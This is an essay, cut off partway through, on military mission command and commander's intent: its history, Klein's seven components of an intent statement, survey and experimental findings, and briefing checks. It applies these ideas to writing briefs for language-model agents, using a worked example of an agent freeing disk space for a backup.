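# Commander's intent and mission command as models for briefing AI agents

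## What mission command is and why it is applied to AI agents

Mission command is a way of commanding in which the superior sets the aim and the limits and the subordinate chooses the method. It developed in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, later took the German name *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics"), and is now part of army doctrine in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany. Its best-known tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, meant to guide subordinates even when the plan no longer works. People who build and study AI systems have borrowed both ideas because software given a long task, like a subordinate in the field, can run into something unforeseen when the person who gave the order is not there to ask.

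The alternative is command by detailed orders (*Befehlstaktik* in German), where the superior also decides the method and the subordinate carries out the steps. Suppose a battalion commander wants to keep enemy reinforcements out of a town. Under detailed orders, a company captain might be told to leave at 0400, take the northern road, cross the stone bridge by 0530 and dig in on the hill behind it. If the bridge is down, the captain can't carry out the order and has no way to work out a better one. Under mission command, the captain might instead be told to keep the enemy from reaching the town from the east, starting at 0600 and continuing until the brigade has left it, and to keep the road open because the ambulances need it. If the bridge is down, the captain can then look for a ford or block the road from the near bank. The captain also knows not to mine the road. This is a constraint,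 something the subordinate must or must not do while pursuing the aim.

Armies that favour mission command still give detailed orders when many units must move in sync, as in a river crossing or an air assault. They loosen control for a pursuit, where opportunities pass quickly.

### The doctrine in its current form

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) is the fullest current statement of the method. It is based on the view that in war no plan covers every possibility, no single person knows enough to make every important decision, and the officer on the spot often sees more than headquarters does.

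The Army takes its definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine, which all the US services share. Intent is "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation ends. It should let subordinates achieve the result on their own "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". It is usually no longer than a short paragraph, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the written order. Subordinates may improvise only within the intent.

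The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The first three have to exist before anyone writes an order. Soldiers gain competence through training, schooling and successive postings, and commanders keep reassessing it because it determines how much they can safely delegate. Trust comes from shared experience, and the Army concedes that there are "few shortcuts" to it. Shared understanding begins with a doctrine and a professional language that every officer has studied, so even hastily assembled units can work. This understanding decays unless people keep talking to each other.

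A commander composes the intent and mission orders for each occasion. A mission order stresses the result, leaves the method to the subordinate, and omits whatever standing procedures cover or the force commonly understands. It can be that short only because of what its readers already know. Military writers therefore distinguish explicit intent, which the commander states, from implicit intent, which is left to shared training, custom and experience.

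Disciplined initiative and risk acceptance apply once the operation is under way. Disciplined initiative means acting without orders or beyond them, but within the commander's intent, when the situation has changed. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer fits, then adjust, and report when they can. If there is time, they contact the commander first. Otherwise, they consider whether the action furthers the higher intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. When they are unsure whether to call or to act on a fleeting opportunity, the Army expects them to act, as long as they stay within the intent. It regards disciplined initiative as a duty. Commanders accept that some of these decisions will go wrong, and they support subordinates who make honest mistakes in training so that those subordinates will be willing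 to make decisions in combat.

The list has changed once in recent years, when the 2019 edition added competence to the six principles in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* of 2012. The 2012 edition had also used "mission command" for the commander's exercise of authority in general. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explained on the Army's behalf that this breadth caused trouble because soldiers were using the term for a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it. The 2019 edition restored the older phrase "command and control" for the general exercise of authority and kept "mission command" for the Army's particular approach to it. No later edition appears to have replaced it. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, listed the same seven principles, and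 Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, still treated the 2019 definition as current in December 2025.

### From Prussia to the field manual of 1982

The Army's history of mission command traces it from Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena, through the reformers Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and Moltke, to the German regulations of 1888. (It dates Jena to 1809 instead of 1806 and calls the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 "Franco-Russian".) The central figure is Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He held that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work and ends up with more than he can do.

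Historians describe a later and less orderly development. David Stahel, drawing on research by Stephan Leistenschneider, starts with the reforms that followed Prince William's regency in 1858, when a cabinet order warned superiors against intervening too early. The new habits had mixed results in the wars of 1864 to 1871. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles attacked on his own initiative before the Crown Prince's army had arrived, and nearly lost the battle. Critics such as Wilhelm von Scherff feared that so much freedom would break down discipline. The word *Auftragstaktik* did not appear in print until the 1890s. According to Leistenschneider, its supporters won the theoretical argument only after the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, in time for the drill regulations of 1906.

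The historian Marco Sigg studied three German army divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception, even though admirers of mission command often point to that army. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at about 5 per cent. Better communications and the custom of leading from the front let senior officers supervise their subordinates closely. Sigg did find generals higher up exceeding their orders, which he attributed partly to ambition and rivalry.

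American officers took an early interest. General William T. Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72, and Emory Upton followed in 1876. According to Patterson's *Commander's Intent* (1995), Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, then adapted German writing on orders for American readers, using examples from the Civil War. In 1905 the Army put much of his thinking into its first formal doctrine, the *Field Service Regulations*. The regulations advised against detailed instructions when an order would take so long to arrive that the situation might change, or when its author could not fully foresee the circumstances in which the recipient would carry it out.

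Swift reserved the full explanation of a commander's intentions for letters of instruction, a looser kind of document written for the larger formations. He expected troops to execute the field order with little modification. In 1906 he wrote that no subordinate outside the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions. Patterson treats that remark as the start of the Army's long argument over how much subordinates need to know.

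The modern revival of mission command dates from the 1980s. Generals such as William DePuy and Donn Starry, preparing for a war in which Soviet forces would outnumber their own, had studied how German units fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. In 1982 a new edition of the Army's main field manual, FM 100-5 *Operations*, made initiative a basic tenet and called for commanders to give mission orders and a clear intent. The manual did not settle what an intent was, and thirteen years later Patterson could still find no standard definition accepted across the Army, although evaluators were already using intent statements to praise units or assign blame.

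Historians therefore have two reasons to doubt that modern doctrine matches German practice. The practice was less consistent than the legend suggests, and where it did exist, it depended on a command culture that no manual can reproduce by translating a word. Jörg Muth ties that culture to the way Prussia and Germany educated their officers. *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* (The Strategy Bridge, 2016) calls "mission command" an imperfect translation and puts the US Army about a hundred years behind in building such a culture. Critics who focus on the present-day Army make a similar complaint without the comparison to Prussia. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) blames institutional pressures that the Army has never formally acknowledged, and an article in War Room, the online journal of the Army War College,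 blames risk aversion and a lack of trust caused by bureaucracy in peacetime garrisons.

Some officers reply that American doctrine should be judged on its own terms, not against a Prussian ideal. That seems fair, but mission command still looks more like a design for how an army ought to work than a description of how armies have usually worked. People who apply it to AI agents are therefore borrowing a design without a long record of success.

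### The five-paragraph order

Swift's format for the order has lasted better than his caution. American officers still write orders in five paragraphs. The captain's order at the bridge would fill them roughly as follows:

1. Situation: the enemy is approaching from the east and the brigade is withdrawing through the town. The mission and intent of the headquarters above also go here.
2. Mission: the task and its purpose in a sentence. Block the eastern approach from 0600 so that the brigade can get out.
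3. Execution: the commander's intent, then the concept of the operation, the tasks for each unit and the instructions for coordinating them.
4. Sustainment: ammunition, fuel, food and medical care.
5. Command and signal: where the commander will be, who takes over if the commander falls, and how to communicate.

Intent thus opens the third paragraph, after the situation and the task and before any detail of method. It gives a broader purpose than the one in the mission paragraph, tying the unit's work to what the higher commander is trying to do. The regulations of 1905 placed it earlier, in a second paragraph titled "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British and Indian troops in Burma in the Second World War, had his staff write all of his orders except the intention, which he always drafted himself.

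### Agents, briefs and the absent commander

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools, and that chooses and takes a series of actions. It runs in a loop. The model receives everything written so far and outputs a request for an action, such as searching a folder, running a program, editing a file or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then outputs its next request. The loop stops when the model signals that the work is done, when it reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person halts it.

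An agent's brief, the counterpart of a military order, is everything the agent receives about a task before it starts. A brief often has several authors. The product's developer writes standing instructions, and the user adds the request. The agent may also get descriptions of its tools, a list of what it has permission to touch, and notes on how a project does things. In larger systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task into parts and writes briefs for the subagents that carry them out. A subagent may know only what the orchestrator tells it about the original purpose.

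Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer records into a new database overnight. At 2 a.m. the new database rejects four thousand records because they have no postal code, and the brief does not cover the case. The agent could leave those records out, fill in a dummy code, turn off the postal code rule, or stop and wait. The right choice depends on why the firm wants the move. If the warehouse will print delivery labels from the new database at 6 a.m., dummy codes will misdirect parcels, and the agent should hold the records back and flag them. If the new database is only a test copy, dummy codes do no harm and stopping wastes the night. A longer list of steps would have helped only if its author had anticipated missing postal codes.

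An agent's question reaches the user in a second, while a Prussian colonel had to wait for a rider, but the answer can still be late because the user is asleep or has twenty agents running, and delegated the job in order not to watch it. Both of the cases in which the 1905 regulations advised against detailed instructions therefore apply, since the author of the brief cannot foresee the circumstances and the answer may come too late. German military periodicals between the world wars debated whether radio had made independence less necessary. With agents, the need for independence depends largely on the length of the task. In a one-minute job, the user sees the result and corrects it, so a statement of intent adds little. Over several hours, the agent makes many decisions between the user's checks, and later decisions rest on earlier ones that nobody has checked.

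Jensen, a professor of strategy at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, an Army general, argue that a soldier could give the commander's intent to an autonomous swarm by stating the objective, the wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The system might reply with an estimate of how likely the mission is to succeed. For this to work, the algorithm must share a set of contextual reference points with the soldier, and they propose that the Army build a "living inventory" of such references as data. The idea is still a proposal, which they illustrate with an imagined battle in 2028. Most of the difficulty lies in giving the algorithm those reference points, which officers pick up over years of map exercises, war games and shared service.

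A user can write an agent a statement of intent and a mission order in an afternoon. The remaining principles are harder to supply. A model may be highly competent and know more military history than any general, but it has never served with the person who briefs it, and it may start each task with no memory of the last unless someone gives it notes. It also can't be disciplined as a soldier can. Armies developed mission command as one system for people who had all been through the same training. Its parts include the statement of intent, the check that subordinates have understood it, the shared background that keeps it short, and the freedom to depart from the plan. It is unclear which of these still work when the subordinate is a machine.

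## What an intent statement contains

Officers have never fully agreed on what belongs in an intent statement besides the purpose and the end state. In the 1990s, students at two US Army schools disagreed about whether it should have two elements or five, and whether it needed a fixed structure at all.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how firefighters, officers and others make decisions under stress and with poor information, gave the most detailed account of what an intent statement contains. In the early 1990s, Klein and colleagues reviewed 35 intent statements with seven officers who each had more than twenty years' service. Commanders had written the statements during exercises at the National Training Center, the US Army's training ground in the California desert. As Stewart (2009) recounts in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, Klein developed a generic script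 with seven slots from this work.

### Klein's seven components

Klein asked what a subordinate would want to know from the person giving an order. *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)* (Batista, 2008) lists the seven answers from Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998): the purpose of the task, its objective, the sequence of steps in the plan, the rationale for the plan, the key decisions that may come up, the anti-goals (outcomes to avoid), and the constraints and other considerations.

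Purpose means the higher-level goal that the task serves. For the captain at the bridge, that is getting the brigade out of the town. Choosing how high a goal to state takes judgement. A reader commenting on Leakey (2015), *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent*, imagined the wider purpose of the Normandy landings as defeating the Nazi regime and restoring international borders, and called this true but a throwaway line. A purpose helps when it is close enough to the task to rule out some actions. A captain who knows that the point is to let the brigade leave also knows that there is no reason to hold the position after the last vehicle has gone.

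The objective is an image of the desired outcome. Klein included two kinds of information here, a brief restatement of the mission and a description of what would count as success. The Marine Corps Association's *commanders intent defined* suggests opening with the words "Final result desired is". One of its examples, to block the enemy north of a road "in order to allow the unimpeded movement of Company C", gives both the objective and its purpose in one sentence.

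The plan sequence is the list of steps: take the northern road, cross the bridge, dig in on the hill. The rationale explains why the commander chose those steps over others, perhaps because the hill overlooks the only road that tanks can use. It is easy to confuse with the purpose, which explains why anyone should block the road at all. If the hill turns out to be so thickly wooded that nobody can see the road from it, the captain who knows the rationale can give up the hill and block the road from somewhere else.

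Key decisions are the choices the commander expects the subordinate to face. The captain may have to decide whether to fall back through the town if tanks arrive while half the brigade is still in it. The commander can't settle this in advance, but naming the decision can get the captain thinking about it before the tanks appear.

Anti-goals are outcomes that the commander doesn't want, even if the subordinate completes the task as worded. The ban on mining the road is a constraint. The matching anti-goal is a road that the ambulances can't use, which also rules out the captain felling trees across it or parking a broken-down truck on it. A careful order may need both, because a constraint is easier to check but an anti-goal is harder to evade.

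Klein considered adding time and resources to the list but decided against it, because schedules and budgets change in messy settings, and people who hold on to the original figures stop adapting. That seems right for estimates, but less so when the time is part of the result, as with the 0600 start at the bridge. A time like that belongs in the objective.

Batista describes the seven items as a template, not a mandatory checklist, and adds that people tend to say too little about their goals and too much about the plan. A shorter version has five steps: here is what I think we face, here is what I think we should do, here is why, here is what we should keep an eye on, now talk to me. Klein and the organisational theorist Karl Weick each credit the other with these steps.

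### What commanders write and what they say they value

Klein collected 97 intent statements. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. He divided each of the 35 statements from the training centre into blocks that held one distinct idea, assigned every block to one of the seven slots, and counted how many statements had anything in each slot.

Of the 35 intent statements, 34 described the desired outcome. Only eight gave a higher-level goal, although the Army expects commanders to understand the plan two levels up. Five contained an anti-goal, according to Stewart's chapter in *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley. Details of the plan made up more than a third of the content, and Klein saw little reason for this, since the plan appears elsewhere in the order.

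Klein suspected that the goals were missing because the exercise involved brigades and battalions but no division or corps, so the commanders had no live higher plan to refer to. Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, offers another explanation. Soldiers who have little say in how they reach an objective don't need the context, and commanders who expect to direct the method may not think to supply it.

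Researchers in Australia and Britain surveyed military personnel about what an intent statement should contain. In 2000 the Australian researcher P. J. Murphy had 76 army officers, from captain to colonel, rate Klein's components on a six-point scale from "very low" to "critical". At the request of Australian military experts, Murphy separated the objective from the image of the outcome, which brought the number of components to eight. In Britain, J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 service personnel, nearly all from the army, to name the kinds of information themselves and then indicate how important each was. Stewart set both sets of results beside Klein's American ones, which were ranked by how often each component appeared in his 35 statements.

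| Component | American statements | Australian officers | British personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 (tied) | 1 | 2 |
| Image of the desired outcome | 1 (tied) | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose (higher-level goals) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan sequence | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | no equivalent |
| Constraints and considerations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | no equivalent |
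| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | no equivalent |

The British ranks skip some numbers because the respondents also named responsibilities, timings and the main effort, which have no place in Klein's list.

All three groups put the objective and the outcome at the top, but they ranked purpose differently. The Australians put it third and the British fourth, and it came next to last in the American statements. Stewart connects this to two styles of order that the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes had distinguished. In "problem bounding", which they associate with Britain, the commander sets the limits within which subordinates find their own solution. In "problem solving", which they associate with the United States, the commander gives fuller guidance on how to reach the objective, often in three times as much detail.

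A smaller survey supports the same conclusion. A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 per cent of the British officers chose the intent, and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent, and the rest split about evenly between the task and its purpose.

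These figures don't allow a fair comparison between armies. The Australian and British figures record opinions, while the American ones record what commanders wrote during a tiring exercise. British officers might well neglect purpose too if they had to issue an order by midnight. Some of the British respondents also weren't sure whether the question concerned the intent paragraph or the whole order. Stewart calls the comparison speculative. The firmer finding is that most of the American commanders didn't state a purpose, though they had good reason to.

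The low ranking of anti-goals is harder to explain by national habit. They came last in both the American and Australian results, and none of the British respondents' categories matched them. Officers may think anti-goals are unimportant, or too obvious to write down. A multinational headquarters experiment described in Stouffer and Farley's volume gives some support to the second explanation. Andrew Leggatt gave more than a hundred participants a series of statements and asked whether each was a true or false account of the commander's intent. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best. All the teams were about equally good at recognising what the commander wanted, but the closest teams were better at recognising what the commander did not want.

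Stewart's suggested explanation is that orders concentrate on what the commander wants to achieve, so knowledge of what to avoid has to come from implicit intent, which people who work near the commander pick up more of. If this is correct, officers can leave anti-goals out because experienced colleagues fill them in, and the omission does the most harm when the reader is a newcomer. An AI agent reading its first brief from a stranger is an extreme case of a newcomer.

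### How method crowds out purpose

One brigade commander at the National Training Center took pride in writing clear intent statements that followed doctrine. One of them is roughly 230 words long. It opens well, with an 18-word sentence that gives the purpose, which is to protect the corps, its rear and the build-up of the forces that would follow. In the next sentence, the commander tells the brigade to attack west, destroy the leading enemy battalion and seize ground it can defend. The next 135 words or so describe the method. A light infantry battalion will infiltrate to secure Hill 780 and block a corridor beside it. A task force will fix the enemy's advance guard and envelop it. Artillery, aircraft and mines will push the enemy into the southern approach, where the task force can shoot at it directly. The last sentence gives the end state.

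Including the hill makes the intent statement too long, and it also takes away the freedom the statement is meant to give. A battalion commander who can't take the hill has then failed to carry out the intent and has no licence to try something else. The commander also can't tell whether the brigade needs the hill itself or only needs the enemy kept out of the corridor, which might be possible from another position.

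At a later briefing in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked what his unit's mission really was. The brigade commander, a little frustrated, replied that if he didn't get this right, the neighbouring task force would "not be able to get through". This remark was more useful than the written paragraph because it told the battalion commander who depended on the result and what would happen to them if he failed, and it left the method to him.

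The US Army has struggled to limit how much method its intent statements contain. Its standard format includes an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state. According to Leakey, a retired armour officer who teaches at the Army's staff college, the key tasks in too many statements grew over two decades into a "laundry list" of everything the commander thought necessary. Staffs could no longer tell which tasks were key, and many read the list as a plan they had to follow. The Army removed key tasks from the intent statement in March 2010 and restored them in May 2012.

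Leakey thinks the Army was right to restore key tasks, because an optional purpose and a "cookie cutter" end state left subordinate commanders little to plan from. He recommends a short list of tasks, each with its own reason, such as controlling a border to dissuade the enemy from intervening. He objects to phrases like "aggressively mass effects" because the adverb is unnecessary when no unit would set out to mass effects timidly.

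Captain Andy Wiltshire describes the British version of the complaint in Wavell Room's *Intent Statements* (2021). The British Army's manual recommends three parts: the overall purpose, the objectives and effects grouped by time or place, and a summary of what success looks like and what comes next. Wiltshire had hardly ever seen anyone follow this format. On the exercises he had attended, junior officers hoping for a summary of the commander's thinking got a to-do list of capitalised verbs, code names and acronyms. He proposes writing the opening part in English plain enough for a lance corporal. His own example, for an imaginary attack on York, begins well, with a wish for speed, darkness and a spirit of "pursue until apprehended". Its second paragraph returns to capitals and abbreviations, which he keeps on purpose because they link the intent to the rest of the staff work. The nearest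 thing to a reason for taking the river crossings comes in the last sentence: other forces will pass through them to continue the offensive.

Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, found that some company commanders padded their intent statements because they copied the form of the ones they received from battalion and brigade, including matters far beyond a company's reach. Others had several conflicting missions and tried to include them all. Dotterer advises commanders to decide which single thing matters most and then complete the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must ...", because their answer is most of the intent.

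### Stating priorities or prescribing actions

Examples of bad intent statements don't show that better ones would produce better decisions, but one experiment tested something close to this. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) used a simulated law-enforcement task to compare intent statements that set out the values by which subordinates should prioritise their actions with statements that prescribed the commander's preference for specific actions.

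To see how well subordinates had understood, the researchers had them rank possible courses of action and measured agreement with the commander by rank-order correlation, which equals 1 when two people put a list in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The best-known such measure, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of actions and d is the difference between the two ranks of each action. With four actions, the correlation is 0.8 if the subordinate swaps the commander's first and second choices, and −0.8 if the subordinate swaps the first and last. Researchers learn more from a ranking than from a single choice, because events have often just made the commander's favourite option impossible.

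When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements that gave values produced more agreement than those that prescribed actions. For example, one police commander might say that the safety of bystanders matters more than the arrest, and the arrest more than recovering the stolen goods, while another might order a roadblock on the main street. If the suspect leaves the car and runs into a crowded market, the officers at the roadblock have no guidance, but those who know the priorities can work out that they should follow at a distance.

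The result comes from one simulated task and concerns agreement with the commander, which is useful only if the commander's priorities are sound. It is still relevant to Klein's list, because none of its seven items is a ranking. A statement can include all seven and leave the subordinate to guess what to give up when the purpose and the constraints conflict. A ranking would fit best under constraints and other considerations.

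Discussion, as well as wording, can raise agreement about what an intent means. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) describes a pocket card that helps army companies run short "what if" discussions, and reports a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. After two hours, shared interpretation of the commander's intent had improved. The sample scenario starts from an intent that reads "Mission first. People always." That is also a statement of values, of a kind, but a soldier would need to hear the commander apply it to a few awkward cases before using it to decide anything.

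### The case for dropping the paragraph

In *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), Lieutenant-Colonel Matthew Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, draws a more drastic conclusion from the same evidence: the separate intent paragraph is recent, adds little and should be dropped. He had proposed in an earlier article cutting it down to purpose and end state, but he would now move the purpose to the mission statement.

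Rolls begins his historical argument with the Canadian manuals of 1939 and 1949, which divided an order into information, intention, method, administration and intercommunication. The "intention" was what officers now call the mission. Rolls points out that when Field Marshal Slim boasted of always drafting the intention himself, he meant that short paragraph, as there was no separate statement of intent to write. A Canadian staff manual of 1991 still didn't require one. By 2007 doctrine required commanders to describe how they saw the battle unfolding, the acceptable risk, the end state, the criteria for success and the key tasks. Rolls thinks most of this repeats other parts of the order, and that the rest has doubtful value when an order has to go out fast.

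He also cites Klein's counts, and an experiment in which company commanders' decisions matched the battalion commander's intent about a third of the time. (Rolls puts the share of statements with a purpose at 19 per cent; Stewart's figure of eight in 35 comes to 23.)

Lieutenant-Colonel Jon Cox had replied to the earlier article. By Rolls's account, Cox largely agreed that Canadian intent statements were poor, but blamed weak writing. Cox feared that drafting rules would restrict commanders' freedom to express themselves and "limit flexibility and mission command". Rolls answers that he is offering best practice and that commanders may still write the section as they see fit. He thinks the officers write badly because the schools have taught them a flawed idea.

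The history shows that an army can fight without an intent paragraph, but not that the paragraph is useless. Rolls also overstates the history when he says that Allied doctrine had no precedent for it before the 1990s, since the American field manual of 1982 already called for a clear intent. The armies that did without the paragraph were not models of initiative either. Stewart quotes a description of the British Army of the Second World War as "ponderous and positional", despite the good sense in its regulations. The poor quality of present intent statements is as much a reason to improve them as to abolish them.

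Rolls's specimen order suggests that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In it, a battle group has to seize two river crossings so that another can pass through and make the main attack. The order opens with the higher commander's mission and end state, includes the purpose in the mission sentence, and then gives each company a task and a reason for it. It has no separate intent paragraph, but it keeps most of what one would contain, in places where a reader will find it. It leaves out anti-goals, as did nearly all the statements Klein studied.

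The proposal depends on a full order that states the purpose elsewhere. An AI agent's brief is often a request of one or two sentences, without a higher commander's plan or a list of neighbouring units' tasks. If the writer leaves out the purpose, the agent may have no other way to find it.

### A worked example: making room for a backup

Suppose a small shop runs its website and keeps its records on one server. A backup of the shop's data starts at 2 a.m. and needs 200 GB of free disk space, and the disk has only 40 GB free. The owner, who is about to go to bed, gives an agent this order:

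> Delete all logs older than 30 days.

Logs are files in which programs note what they have done. The agent can carry out the order perfectly and still leave the owner with no backup, because the old logs might come to only 120 GB. It can also do real damage. If the payment program keeps its transaction records in files whose names end in ".log", the order as worded covers them. Here is the same order with all seven components:

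> 1. Purpose: We need the space so tonight's backup of the shop's data can finish.
> 2. Objective: When the backup starts at 2 a.m., the disk has at least 200 GB free and customers can still place orders.
> 3. Plan: List the logs older than 30 days, delete the oldest first, and check the free space as you go.
> 4. Rationale: I picked old logs because they are large and nobody reads them after a month.
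> 5. Key decisions: If the old logs don't free enough, you may also compress newer logs. If you are still short at 1 a.m., message me and leave everything else alone.
> 6. Anti-goal: I don't want a backup that finishes only because it skipped some of the shop's data.
> 7. Constraints: Keep every payment record, whatever its file name. Don't stop or restart the shop's programs. If you can't meet every aim, protecting the payment records comes first, then keeping the shop running, then finishing the backup.

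An agent that knows the purpose of a task can decide whether it still needs doing. If it finds that the shop's technician has already moved the backup to a bigger disk, it can report that and leave the logs alone, instead of deleting them unnecessarily as it would have if given only the order.

The objective of 200 GB free gives the agent a stopping point. If only 160 GB is free after it has deleted every old log, it can tell that it hasn't finished. If the old logs are larger than the owner thought, it can stop at 200 GB and keep the rest, which is sensible because deletion is hard to undo.

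The plan leaves the agent the least to decide. It sets a default order of work and has the agent check the free space after each deletion. The check matters because, on a Linux server, deleting a file that a program still has open frees no space until the program closes it.

The rationale lets the agent recognise an exception. Suppose it finds a two-month-old log that someone opened yesterday, next to a note about a fault in the checkout page. The owner chose old logs assuming that nobody reads them, but somebody is reading this one, so the agent can keep it and look for the space elsewhere.

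Because the owner has named the key decisions, the agent can compress newer logs at midnight without waking anyone. The owner has also specified when the agent should stop trying by itself. Without that instruction, an agent 20 GB short of its target would have to choose between giving up and searching the disk for something else to delete.

The anti-goal rules out a shortcut that no other line forbids. Without it, the agent could change the backup's settings to leave out the product photographs so that it took less space and finished on time, and the owner wouldn't find out until the disk failed.

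Under the constraints, the agent must look inside any file that might hold payments before deleting it, because the file's name doesn't prove what it contains. The constraints also rule out restarting the web server to free the space used by a large old log that the server still has open, since a restart would take the shop offline. The agent must find that space another way. If it can reach 200 GB only by deleting payment records, the ranking requires it to let the backup fail and report the failure.

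The full version takes about 150 words, well within the range of most of the statements that Klein collected, and an owner will not want to write that much for every chore. Dotterer's unfinished sentence helps with the cutting. If the agent does nothing else tonight, it must keep the payment records safe, which the bare order didn't mention. A shorter brief could then read:

> Free up 200 GB by 2 a.m. so that tonight's backup can finish. Start with logs older than 30 days. Don't lose any payment records or take the shop offline, even if that means the backup fails.

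This keeps the purpose, the objective, the two constraints and most of the ranking. It leaves out the permission to compress newer logs, the 1 a.m. message and the warning about a partial backup, so the agent has to guess again on those three points.

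## Checking that the intent has been understood

An officer who has given a clear order still doesn't know how subordinates have understood it. Armies check by having subordinates brief the officer twice. Right after receiving the order, they explain what they understood, and once they have a plan, they explain what they will do. The US Army calls the first the confirmation brief and the second the backbrief.

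### Who speaks, and when

Subordinates give the commander a confirmation brief within minutes of receiving the order, before they disperse. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a chapter of a 1998 US Army newsletter, says each subordinate should cover the commander's intent as they understand it, their own task and purpose, and how their mission relates to those of the other units.

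The captain at the bridge might say that the company will keep the enemy out of the town from 0600 so that the brigade can leave, while the neighbouring company watches the ford to the north. If the captain has confused 0600 with the time to set off, the commander can correct the mistake on the spot. If the neighbouring commander looks puzzled at the mention of a ford, everyone at the map learns that nobody was going to watch it. The confirmation brief is good at catching misheard times, missed tasks and a forgotten purpose. It can't catch flaws in the captain's plan, because the captain hasn't made the plan yet.

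The backbrief then follows, once the captain has gone away and made a plan. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual for commanders and their staffs, describes it as a briefing in which subordinates explain how they intend to accomplish the mission, from start to finish. The backbrief catches errors of method, such as allowing half an hour for a march that takes an hour, or planning to park trucks across the road that the ambulances need. It can also expose the commander's own errors. If three captains are all counting on the same engineers, the commander has probably promised them to more than one captain.

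Crissman, a retired US Army officer, describes both conversations from the commander's side in *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*. In early 2007 he commanded an 850-soldier task force in Anbar, then one of the most violent provinces in Iraq. He planned to open three police stations in the worst parts of a city and staff them with American soldiers and Iraqi police. After giving the order, he gathered his six subordinate commanders around a large map. The commander of the main effort spoke first and the others followed, mostly from memory, pointing at the map. Because they could hear one another, they noticed where one unit would need another's help and began to arrange it.

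Before the operation, Crissman visited each of them for a backbrief. Most had built a large model of their part of the city. They walked him through the operation step by step and told him where they depended on other units and what worried them. He gave his staff new instructions in response. On the night, many actions didn't go as planned, but the leaders on the ground adapted and the operation succeeded. Crissman gives the intent statement and the two checks much of the credit. That is plausible, but one commander's memory of a success can't show how the night would have gone without them.

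Sources agree more on the steps than on what to call them. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an Army manual on artillery support, uses the same word for the conversation in which subordinates repeat what the commander wants and why, and for the later one in which they explain how they will do it. In Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose*, a commanding officer expects the confirmation brief to cover how subordinates intend to accomplish the mission, which the Army leaves to the backbrief.

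Both checks take little time and effort, and they come early. An article on staff work, the U.S. Army's *Planning*, calls hard questions at this stage "inconvenient but fixable". At the rehearsal, the same question would require a change to the order, and once the operation has started it may be too late to fix the problem. According to *Backbriefs*, many units hold no other rehearsal because these checks are so easy, although walking through the operation reveals more problems than talking about it.

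A full rehearsal reveals more, partly because it includes setbacks. As the U.S. Army describes it, leaders move markers over a model of the ground while an intelligence officer plays the enemy. At each decision point, the commander chooses whether to continue or switch to a prepared alternative. The group later returns to that point and plays out the alternative. This tests how subordinates will act when the plan changes, but only for changes the staff has already thought of.

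### Shattuck's two reports

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck, who taught behavioural science at West Point, wanted to know what happens when nobody has rehearsed the change, and he published his results in 2000. His experiment involved four active-duty battalions: two of tanks, one of mechanised infantry and one of cavalry. The battalion commanders knew that he was studying intent, but their company commanders, four in each battalion, thought they were practising writing orders.

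Each battalion commander received a brigade order that Shattuck had adapted from an exercise at the National Training Center. The order was to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

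An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion, describing what had happened and how things now stood. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, the companies had completed their missions with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to work out a response to either report.

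The battalion commanders first said how they expected each company commander to respond to two reports. The 16 company commanders then gave their own answers, explaining their reasoning aloud. The battalion commanders compared those answers with what they had expected and judged that 17 of the 32 matched.

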